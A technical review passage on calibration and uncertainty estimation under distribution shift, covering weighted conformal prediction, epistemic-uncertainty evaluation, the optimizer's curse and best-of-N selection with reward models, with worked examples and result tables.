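Importance weighting tries to make the whole distribution of familiar inputs match the new one. Calibration needs less: as Dong and colleagues proved, only the average true probability at each stated probability has to match. Their paper, from May 2026, turns this condition into a training method:

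1. Add an extra output layer to the network and train it on familiar labels to estimate P(Y | X).
2. Group familiar and new inputs by the probabilities that the main output gives them.
3. In each group, compare the extra layer's average estimate for familiar inputs with its average for new ones. The loss is the average difference, weighted by the number of new inputs in each group.
4. Train the network to reduce this loss along with its usual classification loss.

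The method never divides one density by another, so a few huge weights cannot dominate it. Dong and colleagues tested it on simulated data, drawings and photographs of the same objects, and three collections of digits. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, while SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. In each digit test, they trained on two collections and measured ECE on the third. These are the results for LeNet-5, a small image network:

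| New collection | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Expectation consistency | Calibration with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| USPS | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

Expectation consistency removed about two thirds of the calibration error without any new labels, whereas temperature scaling on familiar data barely reduced it. But on house numbers the remaining error was about twenty times what the researchers achieved with new labels, and they needed those labels to measure it.

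The condition still assumes that P(Y | X) is the same in both populations. That is reasonable for digits, since handwriting style doesn't change which digit was written. Estimating P(Y | X) for new inputs is harder, because the extra layer learns only from labels for familiar inputs and shares the rest of the network with the main output. Suppose both outputs give 80% to a group of inputs, and the true frequency is 80% for the familiar inputs in the group but 40% for the new ones. The loss for that group is zero, but the calibration error on the new inputs is 0.4, so a low loss does not show that the model is calibrated on the new data.

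### Conformal intervals and average coverage

Conformal prediction can turn almost any model's numerical predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, measures the model's absolute errors on labelled data kept out of training. With 99 such errors, a 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error.

If the new input comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we rank it among the other 99. The probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99 is therefore at least 90/100. This holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, although a poor model will have wide intervals.

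Under covariate shift, the new input's error is no longer equally likely to take each place. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each held-out error a share of the total weight:

share of error i = w(x_i) / [ Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x) ]

The error for the new input x is unknown, so its share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinitely large error. The interval extends to the smallest error at which the accumulated shares reach 90%. If the new input's share is above 10%, the interval is infinite. With the 10,000 points from the earlier example, this would happen to an input with a weight of 3,000, whose share would be 3,000/22,990, or 13%.

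They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test points without a shift, and 82.2% after they resampled the test points to create one. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Resampling from the original measurements guaranteed overlap, which is rarely certain outside an experiment.

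Coverage also varied more between random splits of the data after weighting. Ordinary intervals varied just as much when built from only n_eff held-out points. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give lower coverage. With an effective size of 40, it could easily be five percentage points lower. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies a stricter guarantee, which holds with high probability for the calibration set actually used. Achieving it requires running the weighted method at a higher nominal level, which widens the intervals.

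The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over new inputs. It does not apply to each input individually, and it can hold even if the intervals miss most points in one region, as in the earlier example of near and distant points. Tibshirani and colleagues call coverage at almost every input, for every possible population, "far too strong" a requirement, but an engineer about to synthesize one particular protein would need that kind of guarantee.

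### Designed proteins with known weights

Design has one advantage over most shifts, which is that the designer chooses how to generate the new inputs. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, use this to calculate the weights exactly. They draw new proteins at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(λ · predicted fitness)

Fitness is the property the designer wants, such as brightness. A higher λ means stronger optimization. If every sequence was equally likely in the training data, a sequence's weight is proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness). At λ = 6, a protein with a predicted fitness one unit higher has about 400 times the weight, so the effective sample size can fall quickly.

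A model trained on the labelled proteins picks the new ones, so the new proteins are not independent of the training data. When labels are plentiful, holding some out for calibration solves this, and the ordinary weighted method applies. Fannjiang and colleagues had only 96 to 384 labelled proteins, so they used all of them for both training and calibration. The weight for each training point must then come from a model refitted with the new protein in place of that point.

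Their first test used a dataset with the measured brightness of all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at thirteen positions, so they could check every design. Across 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue brightness stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. Intervals widened as λ rose, and with the least data and the strongest optimization, many of them included every brightness in the dataset. Such an interval contains the true value but doesn't help predict it, so coverage should always be reported with interval width.

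The widths did help in choosing λ. For red brightness, the average prediction kept rising with λ, so a designer who looked only at predictions would have kept increasing it. But beyond λ = 2, the whole interval became less likely to lie above the brightness of a parent protein.

A second test, on proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, had 10,000 held-out sequences for calibration. Coverage again stayed close to 90%, but at the highest setting, λ = 7, more than 17% of designs had infinite intervals.

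These results depend on drawing designs at random from a distribution that overlaps the training data. A program that always returns the highest-scoring protein gives every other protein a probability of zero. Unless that protein is already among the calibration points, they all have zero weight and the interval is infinite.

### Certifying individual candidates

*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Choi, 2026) applies the same weights to a list of candidates from an optimizer. The method calculates a conformal lower bound on each candidate's true value and accepts the candidate if the bound is above a target. It assumes the optimizer samples in proportion to the exponential formula, which is only an approximation for most real optimizers.

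The experiment used an invented function and 300 candidates in each of 40 runs, with bounds meant to hold 90% of the time:

| Rule | Candidates accepted | Coverage of the bounds | Accepted candidates below the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the prediction | 100% | – | 59% |
| Unweighted conformal bound | 50% | 41.6% | 22.7% |
| Weighted conformal bound | 16.7% | 99.0% | 0.4% |

The theorem does not explain this large improvement, because it requires the true weights and overlap between the training data and the candidates. The experiment has no such overlap, since the training range ends at 1.5 and every candidate lies between 1.55 and 3.0. The stated uncertainty also helped. Choi constructed it to grow with distance from the training range and added an extra bump centred at 2.60, almost exactly where the model overestimates most. The experiment does not test a model that is confident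 there, as a real one might be.

Even with perfect weights, the guarantee applies to one fresh candidate and may not hold among the accepted ones. Suppose the bounds fail for 30 of 300 candidates, as a 90% guarantee allows, and 50 candidates pass. A bound that is too high is more likely to pass, so all 30 failures could be among the 50. Choi recommends combining the method with conformal selection, a related procedure that limits the expected share of false acceptances.

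### When the model may have seen the test

Labels can also lose their value without any distribution shift if the model trained on them. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (November 2026), Talwar asks what an evaluator can learn from a test set that was available during training. The paper leaves distribution shift aside, so the limits it identifies apply even when the test set comes from exactly the right population.

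The main negative result again compares two models that the evaluator cannot tell apart. Suppose the questions in a public test account for 10% of what users ask. One model answers everything correctly, while another has memorized the test and gets everything else wrong. Their outputs on the test are identical, but their true error rates are 0% and 90%, so any estimate is off by at least 45 percentage points for one of them.

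Talwar proves that accurate evaluation from such a test is possible if and only if a small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the population. Some uses nearly meet this condition. In a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, 10,000 words accounted for nearly 93% of all occurrences, so a speech system that had memorized those words would still serve its users well. Inputs far from the training data are rarely so repetitive.

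Fresh unlabelled inputs help only in special cases. Otherwise, the evaluator needs enough labelled points to determine the true labelling rule across the population, no matter how many unlabelled inputs are available. Talwar's examples of cases where they help use rules with a known mathematical structure, such as whether a certain set of bits contains an odd number of ones. That structure lets an evaluator check a model's answer for one input against its answers for related inputs, but diagnosing disease from a scan has no comparable rule.

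Labelling fresh examples from the new population, by contrast, works whatever that population is. The results cover scores that average over individual examples, such as the Brier score, but not ECE. By a standard bound, about 740 fresh labels are enough to measure a Brier score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however complicated the model or the inputs are.

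## Testing a model's uncertainty about its own knowledge

With enough fresh labels, an evaluator can measure a Brier score on any population. Checking a model's epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of knowledge, is much harder. In the earlier example, the forecast was 50% for both coins, but the candidate models agreed about the first and were split between 90% and 10% on the second. An evaluator who sees a single toss of each coin can't tell how much the candidates should have disagreed. Similarly, an evaluator can observe whether a patient is ill, but not the patient's true risk or how unsure a model with that training data should have been about it.

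The disagreement still matters because a designer uses it to penalize candidates whose proxy scores may be wrong. Researchers call a distribution over probabilities, such as "90% or 10%, equally likely", a second-order distribution, but "belief" is a simpler term.

### Why a single outcome cannot reward the right spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss does for beliefs what the Brier score does for probabilities. Suppose a forecaster reports a belief R, sees the outcome y and receives the loss L(R, y). If the forecaster's real belief is Q, the expected loss is

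E_{p∼Q}[ p · L(R, 1) + (1 − p) · L(R, 0) ] = m · L(R, 1) + (1 − m) · L(R, 0)

where m is the mean of Q. The spread of Q has dropped out. Two forecasters who hold the beliefs about the two coins both have m = 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss for both of them. A strictly proper score would have to make "certainly 50%" the better report for one forecaster and "90% or 10%" the better report for the other. No loss can do both.

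Bengs and colleagues prove negative results for two broad families of losses, covering both classification and regression, and conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper score for beliefs. The Brier score of a belief's mean is proper, since an honest report never does worse on average than another, but it isn't strictly proper because it gives the same score to beliefs with the same mean and different spreads.

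This is a practical problem for evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output a belief directly. A natural loss is the Brier score averaged over the reported belief:

E_{p∼R}(p − y)² = (mean of R − y)² + variance of R

Reporting variance only increases the loss. For the second coin, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, while claiming to be certain of 50% reduces it to 0.25. Developers therefore add a term with weight λ that rewards spread, and the choice of λ then largely determines the spread.

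Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what belief several common versions of evidential deep learning reach with unlimited data. If the true probability of a yes is q, that belief is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + q/λ and 1 + (1 − q)/λ. For a fair coin, its standard deviation is still 0.14 at λ = 0.1 and 0.05 at λ = 0.01 after infinitely many tosses. In their experiments, reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although accuracy improved. They argue that these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

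Shen and colleagues also point out that the impossibility result covers only losses averaged over outcomes. Researchers can instead construct a target belief and train the model to match it by minimizing a divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions match. A divergence can separate the two coins because their target beliefs differ. In their own method, Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one network to reproduce the range of those networks' predictions.

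The reply is correct, but a low divergence shows only that the network copied the target well, not whether the target had the right spread, because the divergence is calculated without observed outcomes.

### Comparing with an exact posterior

In Bayesian statistics, an obvious target for a model's uncertainty is the posterior, the belief that follows from the prior assumptions and the data by Bayes' rule. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximates the posterior by sampling settings of a network's weights roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialized chips to run HMC on modern image networks, then used the samples as a reference for methods that need less computation. Ensembles came closer to the HMC samples than mean-field variational inference did. Seligmann and colleagues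 also compared newer methods with HMC samples.

Comparing a method's posterior with the exact posterior tests only the approximation. If the assumptions are wrong, the exact posterior can be badly wrong too. Suppose the prior allows only two equally likely possibilities, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The coin is actually fair and gives 51 heads and 49 tails in 100 tosses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 9 and each tail divides them by 9, so two more heads than tails make the odds 81 to 1. The exact posterior assigns almost 99% probability to a wrong answer, and a method that reproduces it exactly would still get a perfect score on this test.

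With real networks, too, the HMC samples predicted well on familiar images but surprisingly badly on corrupted ones, often worse than an ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the data contain no evidence about the weights attached to it. Those weights keep random values from the prior, which add noise to the prediction when the pixel changes. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero instead. So if a method's predictions are close to the posterior's on familiar images, that is little reason to trust the method on unfamiliar ones.

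### Retraining on new datasets

Another possible target is how much the prediction would change with different training data. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues proposed drawing many training sets from a known process, training the same kind of network on each, and using the range of predictions as a reference. They warn that this range is not necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network's design and training method.

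Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extended the reference to include the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. The total variance of the predictions then splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance between starts on the same data + variance between datasets of the average prediction

An ordinary ensemble trains every member on the same dataset, so it can show only the first part. To measure both, they trained ten networks on each of 20 simulated datasets. The function to be learned oscillates quickly on the left, where there is little noise, and slowly on the right, where there is a lot. They then compared the reference with the spread that common methods report from a single dataset:

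| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 training points | Epistemic variance, 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference from retraining | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 data points and less than a third with 500. Evidential regression's variance matched the reference at 500 points, but it got there by rising as data was added, when it should have fallen.

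Jiménez and colleagues write that every method falls below the reference, and they recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. But in their own table, the estimates from HMC and the Laplace approximation were about 30 or more times the reference, even with 500 data points. They attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the function from so little data.

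Their more serious objection, and the main reason they call current methods "fundamentally incomplete", is bias. On the left of the simulated data, the networks smooth over the oscillations and all make much the same mistake. Because they agree, their epistemic uncertainty is low. The error ends up in the estimate of noise instead:

expected noise estimate = true noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

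If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the curve is 0.5 too low, the model's noise estimate will be about 0.51. Users would conclude that the outcome is unpredictable, even though a better model could predict it well.

The retraining reference misses bias too, because 200 networks with the same design can all be wrong in the same way. This is a particular concern far from the training data, where the design largely determines how a network extrapolates. If every network continues a curve as a straight line, retraining will show little variance even where the true curve bends. A simulation can measure the bias directly because the true function is known.

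Researchers can't draw new datasets at will when they work with real data, so Jiménez and colleagues split one large dataset into 100 separate parts of 12,067 observations and trained five networks on each. Because each network was trained on only a hundredth of the data, the result would usually overstate the variance of a model trained on all of it.

### Predicting several outcomes together

The impossibility result assumes that each loss depends on one outcome. Two tosses of the same coin are more informative, because the probability of two heads is

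E[p²] = m² + variance of p

This is 0.25 for the coin that is certainly fair and 0.41 for the coin that is 90% or 10%. A forecaster who holds the second belief and sees one head should raise the probability of another from 50% to 82%. So an evaluator can ask for a joint prediction, which gives a probability to every sequence of outcomes, and apply the log score to the whole sequence. These are the expected scores for two reported beliefs, where lower is better:

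| Coins in the test | Reported belief | 1 toss | 2 tosses | 10 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | Certainly 50% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 6.93 |
| The same | 90% or 10% | 0.69 | 1.16 | 3.94 |
| All fair | Certainly 50% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 6.93 |
| All fair | 90% or 10% | 0.69 | 1.65 | 9.85 |

With one toss, all four scores are the same. With two, a model loses points on the biased coins if its spread is too small and on the fair coins if its spread is too large.

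Most inputs have only one outcome, but a model's uncertainty is often shared across similar inputs. If an ensemble disagrees about whether a family of molecules binds well, measuring one molecule should change its predictions for the rest. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea. It generates random classification problems from simulated networks and scores methods on their predictions for single inputs and their joint predictions for several inputs. Some popular Bayesian methods did well on single predictions but poorly on joint ones, and the quality of the joint predictions determined how well the methods did on decision tasks.

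Inputs drawn at random may have too little in common for this to work. In a later paper, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), Osband and colleagues show that each joint prediction needs many more inputs as the dimension of the data grows. They instead draw two inputs at random and build the whole set from repeats of those two, so that the outcomes share a source of uncertainty.

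Joint scores still need many separate unknowns. The table averages over many coins, since a single coin would show only whether one belief happened to be close to the truth. Similarly, if an ensemble is uncertain whether a surrogate overestimates or underestimates drag for all wings of a new type, a thousand simulations of such wings still resolve only that one question. The testbed avoids this problem by generating new problems, but its scores then apply only to the kinds of problem its designers chose to simulate.

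### Regret and repeated human labels

If many people label the same photograph, their answers give an estimate of the true label probabilities for that photograph. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used such labels to test epistemic uncertainty against regret, the part of a model's expected loss that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would avoid. For the yes-or-no Brier score, the expected loss is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), where f is the stated probability and q the true one. The first term is regret, and the second is unavoidable. If 80% of people see a cat and the model assigns 60% to "cat", the expected loss is 0.20, of which 0.04 is regret.

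Regret is a sensible target because common measures of epistemic uncertainty are estimates of it. If a Bayesian model predicts the mean of its belief, the average of (f − q)² under that belief equals the belief's variance. For the second coin, both are 0.16.

A regret–coverage curve is a risk–coverage curve with inputs sorted by epistemic uncertainty and average regret plotted instead of the error rate. Its normalized area measures how well the uncertainty identifies the inputs where the model could have done better.

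Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods, including ensembles, dropout, a Laplace approximation and evidential networks. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The DCIC collection contains eight datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species, with several labels per image. APPA-REAL has several guesses of the age of each person photographed. The researchers also ranked the methods by the tests that people normally use:

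- Out-of-distribution detection checks whether uncertainty is higher on images from a different source than on familiar ones.
- Active learning uses the uncertainty to choose which images to label next, then measures how much the retrained model improves.
- Selective prediction uses the ordinary risk–coverage curve.

The table shows how closely each ranking agreed with the ranking by regret. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

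| Ranking compared with regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, with another random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Detection of similar unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Detection of very different images | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

(DCIC has only one detection test. Its medians leave out three datasets where the regret ranking changed too much between seeds.)

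With only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is imprecise. If they were a random sample of possible methods, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.65. But the regret ranking was highly repeatable on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL, so random variation in training is not the main reason for the disagreement there. Some pairs of methods swapped places between the top and bottom of the rankings. Good detection of unfamiliar images is therefore little evidence that a method's uncertainty estimates identify avoidable errors.

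The tests disagree because each has a different ideal score. The ideal score for out-of-distribution detection is the input's importance weight, which does not depend on the model's predictions. If a classifier labels a photograph of an unusual dog correctly and with the right confidence, its regret is zero, but a perfect detector would still flag the photograph.

In active learning, the ideal score for an input is the improvement over the whole population expected from labelling it. An input with very high regret may be so unusual that labelling it doesn't improve predictions on other inputs. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by choosing images according to their true regret. On DCIC, the median result was 0.2% worse than choosing at random for networks trained on the full range of human answers, and 4.0% worse for networks trained on one label per image. On APPA-REAL, it was better than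 random. On both datasets, choosing by simple scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally worked better than choosing by true regret. Even perfect estimates of regret would therefore do poorly in active learning, which papers often use to test epistemic uncertainty.

Selective prediction agreed much better, but that depends on the data. Suppose one photograph is ambiguous, with an unavoidable loss of 0.24 and a regret of 0.01, while another is clear, with an unavoidable loss of 0.02 and a regret of 0.15. A user who wants few errors should reject the ambiguous one first, and a user who wants to find the model's own failures should reject the clear one. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for any compromise is a weighted sum,

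(1 − λ) · unavoidable loss + λ · regret

with λ between ½ (selective prediction) and 1 (regret alone). Here λ is a weight on two kinds of loss and has nothing to do with the λ in evidential training.

On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the expected loss, and ranking the photographs by either quantity gave almost the same order, so the two tests were almost certain to agree. Training on the full range of human answers makes a larger share of the remaining loss unavoidable. On one dataset of tree photographs, training this way reduced the agreement between the two tests from 0.98 to 0.25.

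The same overlap makes it hard to judge whether a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Critics have pointed to methods whose two estimates are highly correlated, but on CIFAR-10H the true values themselves had a correlation of 0.87. On the two datasets where the true values clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates typically brought its results only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible than using one estimate alone.

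Human labels only approximate true probabilities. With k labels per image, sampling noise adds q(1 − q)/k to the measured Brier regret on average. For the cat photograph, the true 0.04 would become 0.043 with fifty labels and 0.056 with ten. The increase is largest where people disagree most, so it also makes measured regret resemble unavoidable loss more closely than true regret does. Subtracting an estimate of the noise, as Kumar and colleagues do for squared calibration error, would help. People may also disagree because the picture is blurry rather than because what it shows is random.

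A bigger limitation for unfamiliar data is that regret was measured only on ordinary test images, while images from other sources were used only in the detection tests. A ranking by regret could change under shift, as rankings by calibration do. Checking this would require repeated labels for shifted images, which are expensive but possible to collect for photographs. For a molecule, an evaluator could calculate regret in much the same way from repeated measurements, which reveal the experiment's average result and its noise.

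### Epistemic calibration, and a model with no spread

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, June 2026) proposed a test that needs only one label per input. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs for which it reports the same belief, the outcome happens as often as the mean of that belief. For an ensemble, this means grouping inputs by every member's prediction, not just their average.

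Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to a condition on the spread. In each group, the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency should equal their variance. The epistemic calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two. It appears to test whether the members disagree by the right amount, but a line of algebra from the paper's own proof shows otherwise. If r is the observed frequency in a group and m is the members' mean, then

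average of (r − member's prediction)² = (r − m)² + variance of the members

Subtracting the variance leaves (r − m)², so the spread cancels. Here are five two-member ensembles, each in a group where the outcome happens 70% of the time:

| Members' predictions | Variance | Average squared distance from 0.7 | Epistemic calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
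| 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Passing this test is no evidence that a model's epistemic uncertainty has the right size. A calibrated model passes even if it reports no spread, or an arbitrary spread that is unrelated to the outcome among inputs with the same mean.

The test can use the spread of an ensemble's predictions to detect a form of grouping loss that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose the ensemble's mean is always 0.7, but the outcome happens 80% of the time when the members agree and 60% of the time when they disagree. If the two cases are equally common, the ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense but has an epistemic calibration error of 0.01. A developer could use the spread to correct the mean. But discarding this useful information and reporting 0.7 with certainty every time would also bring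 the error to zero, because it would merge the two groups.

Hoarau acknowledges part of this in a theorem showing that an epistemically calibrated model's spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. The paper presents this as a limit on what such models can express. The result also means the test cannot distinguish a meaningful spread from a meaningless one.

In practice, the spread can affect the estimate through the bins. With a hundred members, almost no two inputs receive the same set of predictions, so the estimator groups similar sets into bins. Suppose one bin contains equal numbers of two kinds of input, and the members predict 0.6 and 0.8 for one kind and 0.8 and 0.6 for the other. Each member's average in the bin is 0.7, so if the observed frequency is also 0.7, the measured squared distance is 0. The reported variance is still 0.01, so the error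 is 0.01 even though the mean is perfectly calibrated, and deleting the spread would again remove the error.

This may partly explain the results for random forests, whose many decision trees disagree a lot. In recognizing cats in CIFAR-10 photographs, the forest had an ordinary calibration error of only 0.01 but an epistemic calibration error of 0.04. Overall, it had the worst epistemic calibration of the methods that the test was designed for. Dropout and a closely related method scored best, but this could be because their means were calibrated and their spreads were small.

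To test the spread itself, an evaluator would have to compare it with each input's regret, not with the error in a group's frequency. For the second coin, the forecast of 50% has a regret of (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16 whichever way the coin is biased, which matches the reported variance of 0.16. A model that reported the same 50% with no spread would fail, because its variance would be 0 and its regret would still be 0.16. An evaluator could group inputs by reported variance and check whether each group's average regret matches it, after subtracting label noise. This check requires the true probability for each input, or enough repeated outcomes to estimate it.

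## Measuring calibration at points an optimizer has chosen

Picking the best-looking option breaks calibration even when every input is familiar. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a web page that are in fact equally good. Each test gives an unbiased estimate with a bell-shaped error, and the 95% intervals are exactly right, so about 95 of the 100 contain the true value. The company then picks the version with the highest estimate. That version's interval misses the true value whenever the largest of the 100 errors is above 1.96 standard errors. Each error stays below that limit with probability 0.975, so the winner's interval contains the true value with probability

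0.975^100 ≈ 0.08

The winner's estimate is also about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. Both problems get worse with more options:

| Options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors | Coverage of the winner's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 93% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | almost 0 |

A coverage check on all 100 versions would show no problem. Importance weights wouldn't help either, because every version is equally likely to win, so winners and losers have the same input distribution. Intervals of ±3.28 standard errors would restore 95% coverage for the winner of 100, but calculating that width requires knowing the number of options and the exact distribution of rare, large errors. If an optimizer keeps modifying its best candidate, the number of options isn't clear.

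### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The expected disappointment is the average amount by which that estimate exceeds the alternative's true value. For three equally good alternatives, it is the 0.85 in the table.

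If the true values differ, the best alternative often wins on merit, and the disappointment is smaller. The original paper understated it because of an error in a simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected:

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Best alternative chosen | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
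| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When the true values of two options differ by two standard errors, the analyst picks the better one 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.21 standard errors on average. Usually choosing correctly is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are right.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Let V stand for all the estimates together, μ_i for the true value of option i, and m_i for its posterior mean, E[μ_i | V]. The winner k depends only on V, so once V is known, k is just one of the options, and

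E[μ_k − m_k | V] = 0

whichever option it is. Averaging over V gives an expected disappointment of zero. The same argument applies to intervals. Given V, every 95% posterior interval has a 95% chance of containing its true value, including the winner's. The statistician A. P. Dawid drew attention to this in 1994, and Senn (2008) discusses it in *A note concerning a selection "paradox" of Dawid's*. A posterior already takes all the data into account, so knowing that somebody used the data to pick an option changes nothing.

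For example, suppose true values vary between options with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is then half of each estimate. The highest of 100 estimates averages 3.55, but that option's true value averages 1.77, as the posterior predicts. The ordinary 95% interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time, while the posterior interval contains it 95% of the time.

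The exemption holds on average over options drawn from the assumed prior. If the analyst makes the same assumptions about the 100 equally good web pages, halving the top estimate reduces the overestimate from 2.51 to 1.25 standard errors, and the posterior interval covers the truth about 76% of the time, which is much better than 8% but still far from 95%. Senn found the dependence on the prior disturbing. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) describes one improvement, a hierarchical prior, with which the analyst also estimates from the data how much the options differ. If 100 estimates vary no more than their errors alone would cause, the options are probably almost equal, and the model moves the top estimate nearly all the way to the average.

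Shrinking the estimates can also change the choice. Suppose option A has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 5, option B has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 1, and the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The posterior means are 5.7 for A and 7.4 for B, so the analyst should choose B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that choosing by posterior mean is at least as good on average as choosing by the raw estimates.

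These corrections work well when someone has run many similar experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd (2026) tested one at Meta and reports less bias and better interval coverage than existing methods, even when the method's assumptions were substantially wrong. But for a neural network that scores molecules or answers, nobody knows the right prior, and the errors on similar candidates are rarely independent.

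### The best-of-N identity

Best-of-N selection is the simplest optimizer to analyse. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) rates them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use best-of-N selection in *Whether or Where?* to study which part of a proxy's range an optimizer depends on.

Replace each score by its quantile u, the share of the language model's answers to that prompt that score lower. Quantiles of random answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N answers could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density

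N · u^(N−1)

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u. The expected true reward of the selected answer is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Gui and colleagues credit this identity to earlier work. At N = 64, the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

Suppose a proxy ranks answers well, with Q(u) = u, except that the top 1% of scores all belong to worthless answers that happen to fool it:

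| N | Winners from the top 1% | True reward if Q(u) = u throughout | True reward with a worthless top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

A test on random answers corresponds to the first row, where the defect costs 0.01. At N = 256 it costs almost everything.

The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function cannot change which answer wins, just as it cannot change a risk–coverage curve.

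The formula also shows when more samples do harm. Adding one candidate changes the expected reward by

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here u^N is the chance that the first N answers all fall below quantile u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one lands above it. The weight is never negative, so if Q never decreases, more samples never hurt. Most of the weight lies near u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of the extra sample depends mainly on the curve around the current winner.

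The density N · u^(N−1) is also the importance weight for best-of-N selection. Reweighting a random sample of n labelled answers to represent the winners gives an effective sample size of n(2N − 1)/N². For 10,000 answers, that is about 310 at N = 64 and 39 at N = 512.

### Tail excess and invisible tails

Gui and colleagues propose a statistic that measures only the top of the ranking. The tail excess above quantile τ is

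T_τ = 1/(1 − τ) · ∫_τ¹ (Q(u) − E[R]) du

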